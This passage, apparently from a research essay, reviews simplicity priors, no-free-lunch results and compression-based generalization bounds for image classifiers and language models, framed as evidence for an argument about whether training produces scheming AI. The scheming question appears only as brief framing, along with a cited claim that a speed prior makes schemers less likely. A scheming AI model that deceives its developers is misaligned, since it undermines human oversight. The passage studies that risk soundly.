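Sterkenburg accepts most of these criticisms but thinks that a narrower justification survives for sets of hypotheses. He argues that the simplicity of a single hypothesis depends too much on the language used to describe it, since we can design a language in which any given simple hypothesis becomes complex. The VC dimension of a set doesn't depend on how we describe its members. It also doesn't always increase with the number of adjustable parameters. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but for any number n, there are n points that these functions can label in every possible way as α varies, so their VC dimension is infinite.

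If a set of hypotheses has finite VC dimension, there is a learner that, with enough data, will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever the source of the data. This guarantee is stronger when the dimension is smaller, and no learner has it when the dimension is infinite. So anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to express their assumptions as a simple set, meaning one with low VC dimension, without presupposing that the truth is simple.

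However, the best hypothesis in the set may still be poor. Taken to the extreme, the advice would be to choose a set with only one hypothesis, which would leave nothing to learn. Sterkenburg says that knowledge of the subject must limit how far we simplify. He calls the justification "model-relative" because it depends on the assumptions a learner starts with.

A second paper, Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), covers the case in which each hypothesis has its own prior weight, as in a compression bound. Only these weights then matter, not differences in VC dimension. He quotes a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who first present this result as a formal justification of Occam's razor and then conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The result depends on choosing the description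 language before the sample is drawn.

Sterkenburg still defends accepting a worse fit in return for a higher prior weight, because a learner needs such a trade-off to get the guarantee. But the theory doesn't determine which hypotheses should have the high weights. The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that appeals to simplicity are only indirect appeals to facts about the subject being studied. In his view, fitting low-order curves first works where those curves correspond to the stronger or more probable processes.

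*Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) supports the same conclusion. It compares a learner that penalises complex hypotheses with one that doesn't. The penalising learner is guaranteed to pick the right kind of rule from fewer examples when a simple rule generated the data, while the other learner has the better guarantee when the rule is complex. Sterkenburg cautions that these guarantees are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so they don't show which learner actually needs fewer examples.

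K(h) differs between two languages by at most a constant. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report two objections to the idea that this lets the Solomonoff prior avoid the dependence on language. In a 2016 paper on Solomonoff prediction, Sterkenburg argued that the approach has a hidden assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a computer could work out the patterns in the world. In 2023, the philosopher Sven Neth argued that practical predictions require computable approximations, but the answer to the language problem works only for the uncomputable ideal.

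### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are a more general obstacle to justifying any prior. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling examples with two labels, every learner labels exactly 50% of unseen examples correctly. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help, because whatever the learner predicts for a new example, half of the labellings that agree with the training data give that example the other label. Domingos inferred that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

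Compression bounds are consistent with this. When the labels are random, a short hypothesis almost certainly has high empirical risk, so the bound guarantees very little.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, object to the averaging. If all labellings are equally likely, then nearly all of them are incompressible, and real data are very different. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem that makes the role of compression explicit. For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average logarithmic loss on those labels of at least

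$$\ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta}+c\right)$$

where c is a small constant that depends on the language. For 60,000 random labels in ten classes, guessing gives a loss of 2.30. A classifier with a 3,110-bit description could do no better than about 2.27, leaving c aside. On the true MNIST labels, a classifier of that size gets well over 80% of the images right.

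Goldblum and colleagues tested other data by using trained networks to compress the labels. They added up the bits needed to store the compressed network, the code for running it, and the labels given the network's predictions. For most of the spreadsheet-like datasets they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

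They also trained convolutional networks designed for photographs on spreadsheet data, such as records for predicting airline delays. Each column of the spreadsheet became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no natural relation to each other. The networks still did well on new data, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance. This is useful evidence because nobody had tailored the architecture to the task.

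Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complex ones.

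They conclude from this that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias.

### Which priors the evidence supports

This reply succeeds against a prior that treats all labellings as equally likely. Listing the 60,000 MNIST labels takes about 199,000 bits. If the 3,110-bit classifier mislabels 4% of them, describing the classifier and correcting its mistakes takes about 25,000 bits. A reduction of 174,000 bits could not plausibly arise by chance.

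But the support is empirical, so it extends to new data only if they resemble the old. Goldblum and colleagues start from David Hume's problem of how past patterns can justify expectations about the future, and compressing more datasets doesn't solve it. Sterkenburg would answer that every inquiry starts from some beliefs, and that the useful question is how to improve them. The choice of datasets also introduces a selection effect, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. Keinath-Esmail and Louis ask why "the data that we care about" are so simple.

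Many other priors fit the same evidence. The table applies the square-root bound to the MNIST classifier under several of them.

| Prior | Code length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the compression method | 3,110 bits | 13.5 points |
| The same, but with half the weight on an arbitrary network | 3,111 bits | 13.5 points |
| Another language, with an interpreter of 1,000 bits | at most 4,110 bits | at most 15.5 points |
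| Another language, with an interpreter of 100,000 bits | at most 103,110 bits | at most 77 points |
| Equal weight on every setting of the network's weights | 13,792,000 bits | about 890 points |

The evidence counts heavily against equal weights and hardly distinguishes between the first three priors. A short-description prior isn't always necessary, though, because equal weights are enough when there are few enough models. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples held back from training. With equal prior weight on every model, they put the gap between validation and test error below 3.4 percentage points with 99% confidence, and the square-root bound gives 2.4.

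Researchers measure the bits needed to store a network in a particular format. The network's true Kolmogorov complexity remains unknown, so the measured sizes also don't specifically support a preference for short programs. A prior that favoured networks close to their random starting weights, within the same subspace, could give the MNIST classifier the same guarantee without referring to programs.

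A prior that favours programs that are both short and fast is another serious rival. A short program can print the digits of π, but a network may be unable to learn to predict them. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot implement many short algorithms that would generalise well. The success of neural networks therefore fits a preference for short, fast programs at least as well as a preference for short ones alone. The difference matters for the argument about scheming, because Hubinger grants that a preference for fast algorithms would make schemers less likely.

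## How far image classifiers have been compressed

The argument about scheming starts from the claim that trained networks are highly compressible. The oldest evidence is a series of generalization bounds for image classifiers, in which researchers found shorter and shorter descriptions of the trained networks. They did so partly by changing the training, so the smallest sizes don't apply to networks trained in the ordinary way.

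### Networks that tolerate noise

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They measured how much random noise the trained weights could tolerate instead of shrinking a stored file, since a weight that tolerates noise can be written with fewer digits.

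John Langford and Rich Caruana had already computed similar bounds in 2001 for networks with only two hidden units (internal nodes). They varied one weight at a time to see how far it could move before the training error rose. This doesn't work for large networks, where changing any single weight often has a negligible effect.

Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 MNIST images and simplified the task to telling the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They used SGD to train networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, which mislabelled 1.3% to 1.8% of the test images. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution centred on its trained value, with its own width. The resulting stochastic network draws new weights for each prediction.

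They then ran gradient descent for another 200,000 steps, this time on the PAC-Bayes bound, adjusting the centres and widths together. Wider distributions reduce the KL divergence from the prior but cause more training errors, and the optimisation balances the two. Their prior was also a normal distribution, centred on the network's random starting weights, so the KL divergence depends on how far training has moved the weights.

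The bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while random guessing has an error of 50%. The best bound was for a network with 471,000 weights and a divergence of 5,144 nats. That is about 7,400 bits (0.9 KB), or roughly one bit for every 60 weights. The network with 2.4 million weights had the worst bound, but its divergence was only about two thirds larger than the 471,000-weight network's.

With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats, or about 290,000 bits, and the bound was vacuous. Listing the 55,000 labels would take only 55,000 bits.

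These guarantees are loose, since the stochastic networks misclassified only about 3.5% of test images. They also apply to the stochastic networks produced by the second round of optimisation, not to the networks that SGD found. But Dziugaite and Roy report that with true labels the original weights stayed well within the spread of the noise, so the stochastic networks were close to the originals.

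### Compression with standard tools

Zhou and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2018, applying the methods that engineers use to fit networks onto small devices. They pruned their LeNet-5 by setting the least useful weights to zero, leaving about 6,500, or 1.5% of the total, and rounded those to 16 shared values. The compressed file records the shared values and the positions of the remaining weights. After an allowance for noise tolerance, this gave the compressed size of 6.23 KB and the 46% error bound on the full ten-digit MNIST task.

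They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They chose MobileNet because AlexNet, a classic network for this task, has 61 million weights, which was too many. MobileNet is much smaller, and they pruned two thirds of its weights and rounded the rest, for an effective size of 350 KB. The compressed network labelled 65% of the training images correctly, and the bound on its error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. With five guesses per image, the bound was 89%, compared with 99.5% for random guessing.

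The pruned network classified 60% of the validation images correctly, so the bound was more than 50 percentage points above its real error rate. Zhou and colleagues called their bounds "far from tight". They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and an effective size of 30 KB would have a sharp bound.

Another of their experiments shows why a modest reduction in size is weak evidence of simplicity. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various fractions of the labels randomised, then pruned each version. Half the weights could be removed from every version with almost no drop in training accuracy, even the one trained on completely random labels. The networks trained with more random labels deteriorated faster only under heavier pruning.

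### Training inside a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller sizes in 2022 by restricting training from the start, so that the result would have a short description. They write the network's D weights, θ, as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw$$

Here θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, both generated from a seed and kept fixed. Training adjusts only the d numbers in w, each of which moves all the weights together in one random direction. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, D is about 431,000 and d is 1,000. By the chain rule, the gradient for w is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the transpose of P, so training otherwise proceeds as usual.

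Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how difficult a task is. They looked for the smallest number of dimensions, d, at which a network could still fit its training data. A random 1,000-dimensional slice through a 431,000-dimensional space would almost certainly miss any one point, so training can succeed only if a great many settings of the weights work well.

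An ordinary random matrix of this size would have 431 million entries. Lotfi and colleagues build P from two much smaller random matrices, which makes the method practical for larger networks.

The next step is quantization, which rounds each number in w to one of L allowed values. L is 7 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training continues for 30 more passes through the data, adjusting both the numbers and the allowed values. Rounding is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so it would block the gradient. The method therefore calculates the gradient as if rounding left each number unchanged.

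An arithmetic code then stores the rounded numbers, using fewer bits for the more common values. If a share $p_k$ of the numbers takes the k-th value, the average cost per number is the entropy $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, and the compressed size is at most

$$\lceil dH\rceil+L\left(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil\right)+2$$

bits. The second term pays for a table of the allowed values and their frequencies. With d = 1,000 and L = 7, the table takes 182 bits, and H can't exceed $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$. The total is at most about 2,990 bits, slightly less than the 0.38 KB they report, which also covers their choice of settings.

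Finally, they repeat the procedure for different values of d and keep the best bound. Increasing d reduces training errors but lengthens the description. Their grid has 720 combinations of d, L, learning rate and rounding method, so specifying the chosen one takes less than 10 bits. The best d was 1,000 for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

The table gives the results, all with 95% confidence. It also gives results for networks that Lotfi and colleagues pruned instead of training in a subspace, with the same rounding and coding. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

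| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound | Size with pruning | Bound with pruning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% | 90% |
| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 4.3 KB | 74.4% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | – | – | 99.9% |

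The paper gives the ImageNet bound as 94.1% in its text but 93.5% in both results tables. The difference hardly matters, since bounds for networks trained from scratch varied by about half a point across repeated calculations.

On CIFAR-10, a pruned network took 57.8 KB and had a vacuous bound, while the subspace method needed 1.2 KB. The smaller figure is for a different network, found by training under a tight restriction. So the 2022 sizes show that some fairly accurate classifiers have short descriptions and that restricted training can find them, but they don't measure how far ordinarily trained networks can be compressed.

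### Accuracy given up for size

A bound applies to the compressed network, so researchers can also lower the bound by accepting more training errors in exchange for a shorter description. We can estimate the training error by solving Catoni's formula for it. On CIFAR-10, a size of 1.2 KB and a bound of 58.2% imply that the compressed network mislabels about a third of its training images, while ordinary networks can label all of them correctly. On ImageNet, a size of 46.3 KB and a bound of 93.5% imply a training error of over 70%.

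Compressed to 350 KB, Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet network mislabelled 35% of its training images. The 2022 network is more than seven times smaller, but it has learned much less about the task. So the improvement in the bound from 96.5% to 93.5% is not evidence of a much shorter description of an equally good classifier.

*Position* (2025), an audit of several measures of generalization, similarly argues that if a bound is tight only because the compressed network makes many training errors, it may measure the quality of the compression scheme rather than explain why the original network generalizes. The audit also found that the KL divergence in these bounds barely changes as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how the amount of data changes the problem.

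I find the first point stronger than the second. Anyone who expects a network to learn a fixed pattern would agree, because more examples of the pattern needn't lengthen its description.

A compressed size here is also close to d times log₂ L. The researchers choose d and L from a grid, so the size changes only when they choose different values.

Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that their bound was best for a CIFAR-10 network with only slightly more weights than training images, whereas larger networks tend to do better on new data. The bound favoured the smaller network because, when they varied the width, the compressed size grew with the number of weights, though slowly. The total that MDL minimises was smallest for a larger network than the one with the best bound. That smallest total was 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for a plain list of the labels.

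### Removing structure from the data

If compressed size reflects patterns in the data, destroying those patterns should make networks harder to compress. Lotfi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two networks of 500,000 weights each. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

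On the original images, the convolutional network was more compressible than the MLP and had better bounds. Shuffling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible, and its bounds became worse than the MLP's. The MLP did about as well as before because it does not use the arrangement of the pixels.

With shuffled labels, every bound was 100% for both networks, for every value of d. Small subspaces contained no network that fit the labels, and in large ones the compressed network took more bits to store than the training labels. This result confirms that the method works as it should, but any learning algorithm would give it, because random labels almost never have a short description.

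A network designed with built-in rotational symmetry was more compressible than an ordinary network when both were trained on 12,000 rotated digits, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits. Each network had about 1.45 million weights. As with the shuffled pixels, a network compresses to a smaller size when the assumptions built into its architecture match the data. The compressed size doesn't include those assumptions.

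A last experiment compared SGD with full-batch training. Some researchers think the noise from SGD's small random batches steers it towards solutions that generalise. Full-batch training removes this noise by using the whole training set at every step. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best bound was 75.3% with full-batch training and 74.7% with SGD. On MNIST, full-batch training gave a slightly tighter bound, 11.2% against 11.55%.

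Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the biases of SGD may help but aren't necessary for understanding why networks generalise. Stochastic and full-batch results matched less closely for the small convolutional network behind their CIFAR-10 record, where stochastic training gave 58.2% and the best of three full-batch runs gave 61.4%. Both methods trained within a random subspace, so the comparison doesn't show what either would find without that restriction.

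### Learning moved into the prior

The same paper reports much tighter bounds of 1.4% for MNIST, 16.6% for CIFAR-10, 44.4% for CIFAR-100 and 40.9% for ImageNet. These bounds use data-dependent priors, which are built from part of the training sample.

For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network in the ordinary way on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. They used its weights as the starting point θ₀ and chose a prior that favors networks with a short description relative to θ₀. The bound counts errors only on the other 10,000 images.

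The search for the best subspace dimension d returned zero on every dataset. This leaves nothing to adjust, so the bound applies to the network that had already been trained. Describing that network takes almost no bits because the prior already contains it. The guarantee then amounts to an ordinary validation test, the error rate on 10,000 unseen images plus a margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for a network chosen in advance.

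The network could contain millions of patternless bits without affecting this result. Lotfi and colleagues make the same point, and argue that only bounds with data-independent priors explain the whole of learning. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) attributes the 40.9% figure for ImageNet to their compression method, although the figure that depends on compression is 93.5%.

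*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compared other published bounds that use data-dependent priors with bounds from a simple test on held-out data. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 70% of the data used for the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 16.7%. Testing the network at the centre of the prior gave a bound of 15.6%, and that network's measured error rate was 14.9%. The held-out test gave the tighter bound in nearly every case, so training after the prior was set contributed little or nothing to the PAC-Bayes bounds.

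Transfer learning is an intermediate case. Here θ₀ is a network trained on a different dataset, and the compressed size covers only the changes needed for the new task. Starting from an ImageNet network reduced the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, with changes that compressed to 1.0 KB. That size does not include what the network had already learned from ImageNet.

### The record in 2026

The lowest recent bounds for image classifiers don't use description length. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds of 12.4% for CIFAR-10 and 44.6% for CIFAR-100, both for networks trained from scratch.

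Göring and colleagues train one network on all the data and another on four fifths of it. For each image in the remaining fifth, they find the training images that the second network represents most similarly in its last hidden layer, and predict the label by a vote among those neighbours. If the full network mislabels a new image, then either the vote is wrong, or the second network's label differs from the vote, or the two networks' labels differ. They measure how often each of these happens on images the second network wasn't trained on, add a statistical margin to each rate, and sum the three.

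Their best figure for ImageNet is 23.1%. It is for a classifier that takes a vote among nearest neighbours in the representations of DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model, and it does not measure how many bits the model takes up. On CIFAR-10, the same technique gives 65.8% for a ResNet-18 with random weights, not far above the 58.2% that Lotfi and colleagues got from compression.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) compares compression directly with other approaches. It bounds a target network's error using a surrogate, a second model that has its own error guarantee and rarely disagrees with the target. Surrogates based on compressing the weights gave the second-tightest bounds on MNIST and the third-tightest on CIFAR-10. Some of the other surrogates use sample compression, in which the model can be reconstructed from a small subset of the training examples.

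The 2022 bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet appear to remain the best that compression has achieved for networks trained from scratch with a data-independent prior. They predate *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025), which claims the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10.

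## How far language models have been compressed

Language models are harder to bound than image classifiers for three reasons. The basic theorem assumes independent examples, but language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the tokens in a text are not independent. The theorem also assumes a bounded loss, but a language model's loss has no upper limit. Finally, language models are much larger. GPT-2 small, a modest model from 2019, has 124 million weights, nearly 300 times as many as the LeNet-5 classifier.

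Lotfi and colleagues overcame all three obstacles in 2023, but only for models that could barely write a grammatical sentence. Researchers have since obtained bounds for much better models, mostly by making fuller use of the training data. The descriptions of the models became longer over the same period.

### Documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example, because tokens within a document depend on each other but whole documents can be sampled independently. Their training data, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens in roughly 8 million documents. The loss on a document is its average loss per token in bits, known as bits per dimension (BPD).

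The small uniform probability that they mix into every prediction puts a ceiling on the loss. They call this prediction smoothing. If the model gives token x the probability $p_\theta(x)$ and there are V possible tokens, the smoothed probability is

$$p_h(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x)+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens. With α = 0.1, no token's probability can fall below 0.1/50,257, so the loss never exceeds 18.9 bits. The correct token loses at most a tenth of its probability, which adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss. A larger α lowers the maximum loss but makes good predictions worse. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α after training and kept the best. Recording that choice adds three bits to the description.

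Measuring the loss on all of OpenWebText would have taken three days on eight GPUs, so the bound uses the loss on 10,000 random documents, which took 45 minutes to measure on one GPU. To account for the sampling error, the bound includes a second penalty of about 0.2 bits per token when α = 0.1.

### SubLoRA

Eight million examples are few for a model with 124 million weights, so the description had to be very short. Lotfi and colleagues built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of adjusting a trained model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V:

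$$W=W_0+UV$$

A 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 entries. If U has four columns and V has four rows, together they have only 6,144 entries. Engineers normally start from a trained $W_0$, but here $W_0$ was random and the model learned everything through U and V.

Their method, SubLoRA, combines this with the random-subspace training that had worked for image classifiers. The entries of all the thin matrices depend on one shorter list of numbers, w, through a fixed random projection P:

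$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

As before, training adjusts only w, and rounding and coding follow, here with 11 or 17 allowed values for each number.

Suppose w has 25,000 numbers with 11 allowed values each. They take at most 86,500 bits, or about 11 KB. With smoothing of 0.1, the loss can vary over a range of 18.8 bits, and the square-root penalty is

$$18.8\times\sqrt{\frac{86{,}500\times0.693}{2\times8{,}000{,}000}}\approx1.15\text{ bits per token}$$

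The table gives the best document-level results for GPT-2 small. The top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong.

| Method | BPD bound | Top-1 error bound | BPD on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.41% | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 100% | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 96.52% | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 100% | 4.35 |
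| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% | – |

SubLoRA's bounds are informative, but the model predicts text poorly. Its validation loss is more than 6 bits per token higher than the ordinary model's, so on a typical token it gives the correct token about one seventieth of the probability that the ordinary model does. The samples Lotfi and colleagues print are mostly strings of common words and punctuation. The ordinary model produces readable sentences, but it takes up about 50 MB even after similar rounding, and its bound is far worse than guessing.

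The compressed model learned something about word order. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, all the bounds got worse and the top-1 bound became vacuous.

They also applied SubLoRA to larger versions of GPT-2, and concluded that larger models are more compressible.

| Weights | BPD bound | Top-1 error bound | Top-100 error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
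| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99% | 58.40% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69% | 58.49% |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17% | 59.25% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% | 58.89% |

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. All four larger models have better BPD bounds than the smallest, but by at most 0.17 bits and without a steady trend, and their top-100 bounds are slightly worse. However, Lotfi and colleagues tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest model, which disadvantages the others. They also largely chose the description length themselves. For the larger models, they gave w either 25,000 or 50,000 numbers, so even the model with 849 million weights took at most about 25 KB.

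### Tokens as examples

A collection of eight million documents contains over a thousand times as many tokens as documents. If each token counted as an example, the penalty for a given description would be more than 30 times smaller. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example by using a martingale, a mathematical model of a fair game.

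A gambler bets on fair coin tosses and changes the stake according to earlier results. The rounds aren't independent, since a loss in one affects how much is at risk in the next. But whatever has happened so far, the expected gain from the next round is zero, so the gambler's running total is a martingale.

For a language model, each token is one round. Given the text so far, the model has some expected loss on the next token, averaged over the tokens that might plausibly follow. The gain in that round is the expected loss minus the actual loss. Its average is zero given the earlier text, so the running total is a martingale for any model fixed in advance. Azuma's inequality then limits large totals in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples:

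$$\Pr\left[\text{average gain}\ge t\right]\le e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}$$

Here m is the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the loss. The rest of the proof is the same as before. The guarantee covers new tokens that follow the contexts in the training data, not new contexts.

With so many more examples, severe compression was no longer worthwhile. For GPT-2 small, SubLoRA gave a token-level bound of 10.49 BPD. A less restrictive method, which builds each weight matrix from two sparse ones, gave 7.65. The publicly released GPT-2 small, trained normally and compressed only by rounding its weights afterwards, gave 7.61 and still wrote coherent sentences.

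Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of what has followed the last few tokens. The best bound, 10.5, was for a chain that used only one preceding token. The guarantee for the SubLoRA model is therefore no better than the one for a table of token pairs, while the guarantee for the released GPT-2 is almost 3 bits better.

They then measured the loss of Meta's 2023 LLaMA2 models on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, using versions that other researchers had already rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight. Random guessing would give a loss of 14.97 BPD. Meta hasn't said what data it trained the models on, but this doesn't invalidate the bounds, because the penalty covers the whole rounded model.

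| Model | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
| LLaMA2-7B, chat version | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.83 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA2-13B, chat version | 4.77 | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA2-70B, chat version | 6.40 | 7.08 | 7.68 |

The 70-billion-weight model predicts text better than the smaller ones, but its bound is looser because its description is longer. With 2 bits per weight and smoothing of 0.1, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token for the largest model and 1.2 for the smallest.

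At 2 bits per weight, the chat versions, which Meta trained further for dialogue, have bounds about a quarter of a bit looser than the base versions. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this training hurts generalization in next-token prediction. Both versions have the same number of weights at the same precision, so the difference must come mainly from a higher loss on Amber's text, and it isn't evidence that training for dialogue makes a model more complex.

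### Kilobytes and gigabytes

At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes up about 17.5 GB, roughly 45 million times the MNIST classifier's 0.38 KB. Both have informative bounds because the penalty depends on the description's size relative to the number of training examples.

| Network | Compressed size | Bits per weight | Bits per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | 0.38 KB | 0.007 | 0.05 per image |
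| GPT-2 variant with 849 million weights, SubLoRA | up to 25 KB | 0.0002 | 0.03 per document |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded to 2 bits | 1.75 GB | 2 | 0.01 per token |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded to 2 bits | 17.5 GB | 2 | 0.12 per token |

"Highly compressible" can therefore mean two different things. The first two networks have descriptions thousands of times shorter than a list of their weights, but researchers restricted training to get them, and the GPT-2 model was nearly useless. The LLaMA2 models are useful and were trained in the ordinary way, but rounding only reduces them from the usual 16 bits per weight to about 2.

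For the argument about scheming, the LLaMA2 models are more relevant because they resemble the systems that people use. A 17.5 GB description has room for the uncompressed text of 35,000 books of half a million characters each. This size is only an upper limit, so a much shorter description may exist, but it is also compatible with a model that contains a great deal of arbitrary detail.

Lotfi and colleagues tested which kind of content a model loses first when it is compressed. They trained one GPT-2 small on number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and another on random sequences of the same numbers. Each model learned its sequences. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the patterned ones. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with a 2023 result by Tian Jin and colleagues, who found that smaller models can still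 learn from examples in a prompt but lose the ability to recall facts.

The experiment suggests that models store patterns more robustly than arbitrary content. However, it used 984 patterned sequences of 30 numbers, and random numbers are only a stand-in for memorised facts. It also shows that models trained in the ordinary way will store patternless material when the data contain it.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

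The LLaMA2 bounds get looser with size partly because the amount of data is fixed at 1.2 trillion tokens. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. Training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* derives a bound for models trained this way.

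Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the compressed size divided by the number of training tokens, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With N weights, D tokens and b bits per weight, it is approximately

$$\mathcal{C}\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2$$

The loss of the rounded and smoothed model on new tokens then exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$\mathcal{C}\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}+\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}+\left(\hat R(q)-\hat R(h)\right)$$

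The first term is $\mathcal{C}$ times ln V, the loss of random guessing. It depends on the number of weights per token, which Chinchilla scaling fixes at 1/20.

In the second term, Σ measures the variation in the loss. The model's own probabilities imply an expected loss at each token, and Σ is large if the actual loss is often far from it. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so its whole penalty grows with the square root of $\mathcal{C}$. The new bound uses an inequality that is more sensitive to variation, and the square root appears only in the term with Σ. Catoni's inequality gave a similar improvement for accurate image classifiers.

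The third term is the loss added by smoothing. The last is the quantization gap, the increase in training loss from rounding the original model h to q.

With 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per weight, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9. The paper's estimates for the four terms are then 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 nats per token. Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of roughly 3 nats for the same model, before adding the quantization gap. The training loss is around 2 nats, and the bound would become vacuous at about 11 nats.

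The researchers evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model because rounding failed on it. As the models grew, the bound improved and the quantization gap shrank. The variation fell roughly as $0.27+8337N^{-0.54}$, where N is the number of weights, which gives about 0.39 for a billion weights and 0.31 for seven billion.

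But these two terms are the small ones. At a fixed 4 bits per weight, the first and third terms add up to about 2 nats at every scale, so the guaranteed gap can approach zero only if larger models need fewer bits per weight.

The paper's argument that they do relies on a prequential code, which sends the training data without sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch using the model's predictions, and both then train on it, so their models stay identical. They repeat this for every batch. The total number of bits is the area under the training loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model.

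One can estimate the information in the model alone by subtracting the bits that the data would take if the receiver already had the final model. This leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, part of the loss falls as $D^{-0.37}$, so this area grows as $D^{0.63}$. With ten times the data and ten times the weights, the model would contain only about 4.3 times as much information. The information per weight would fall by more than half, so larger models should tolerate coarser rounding.

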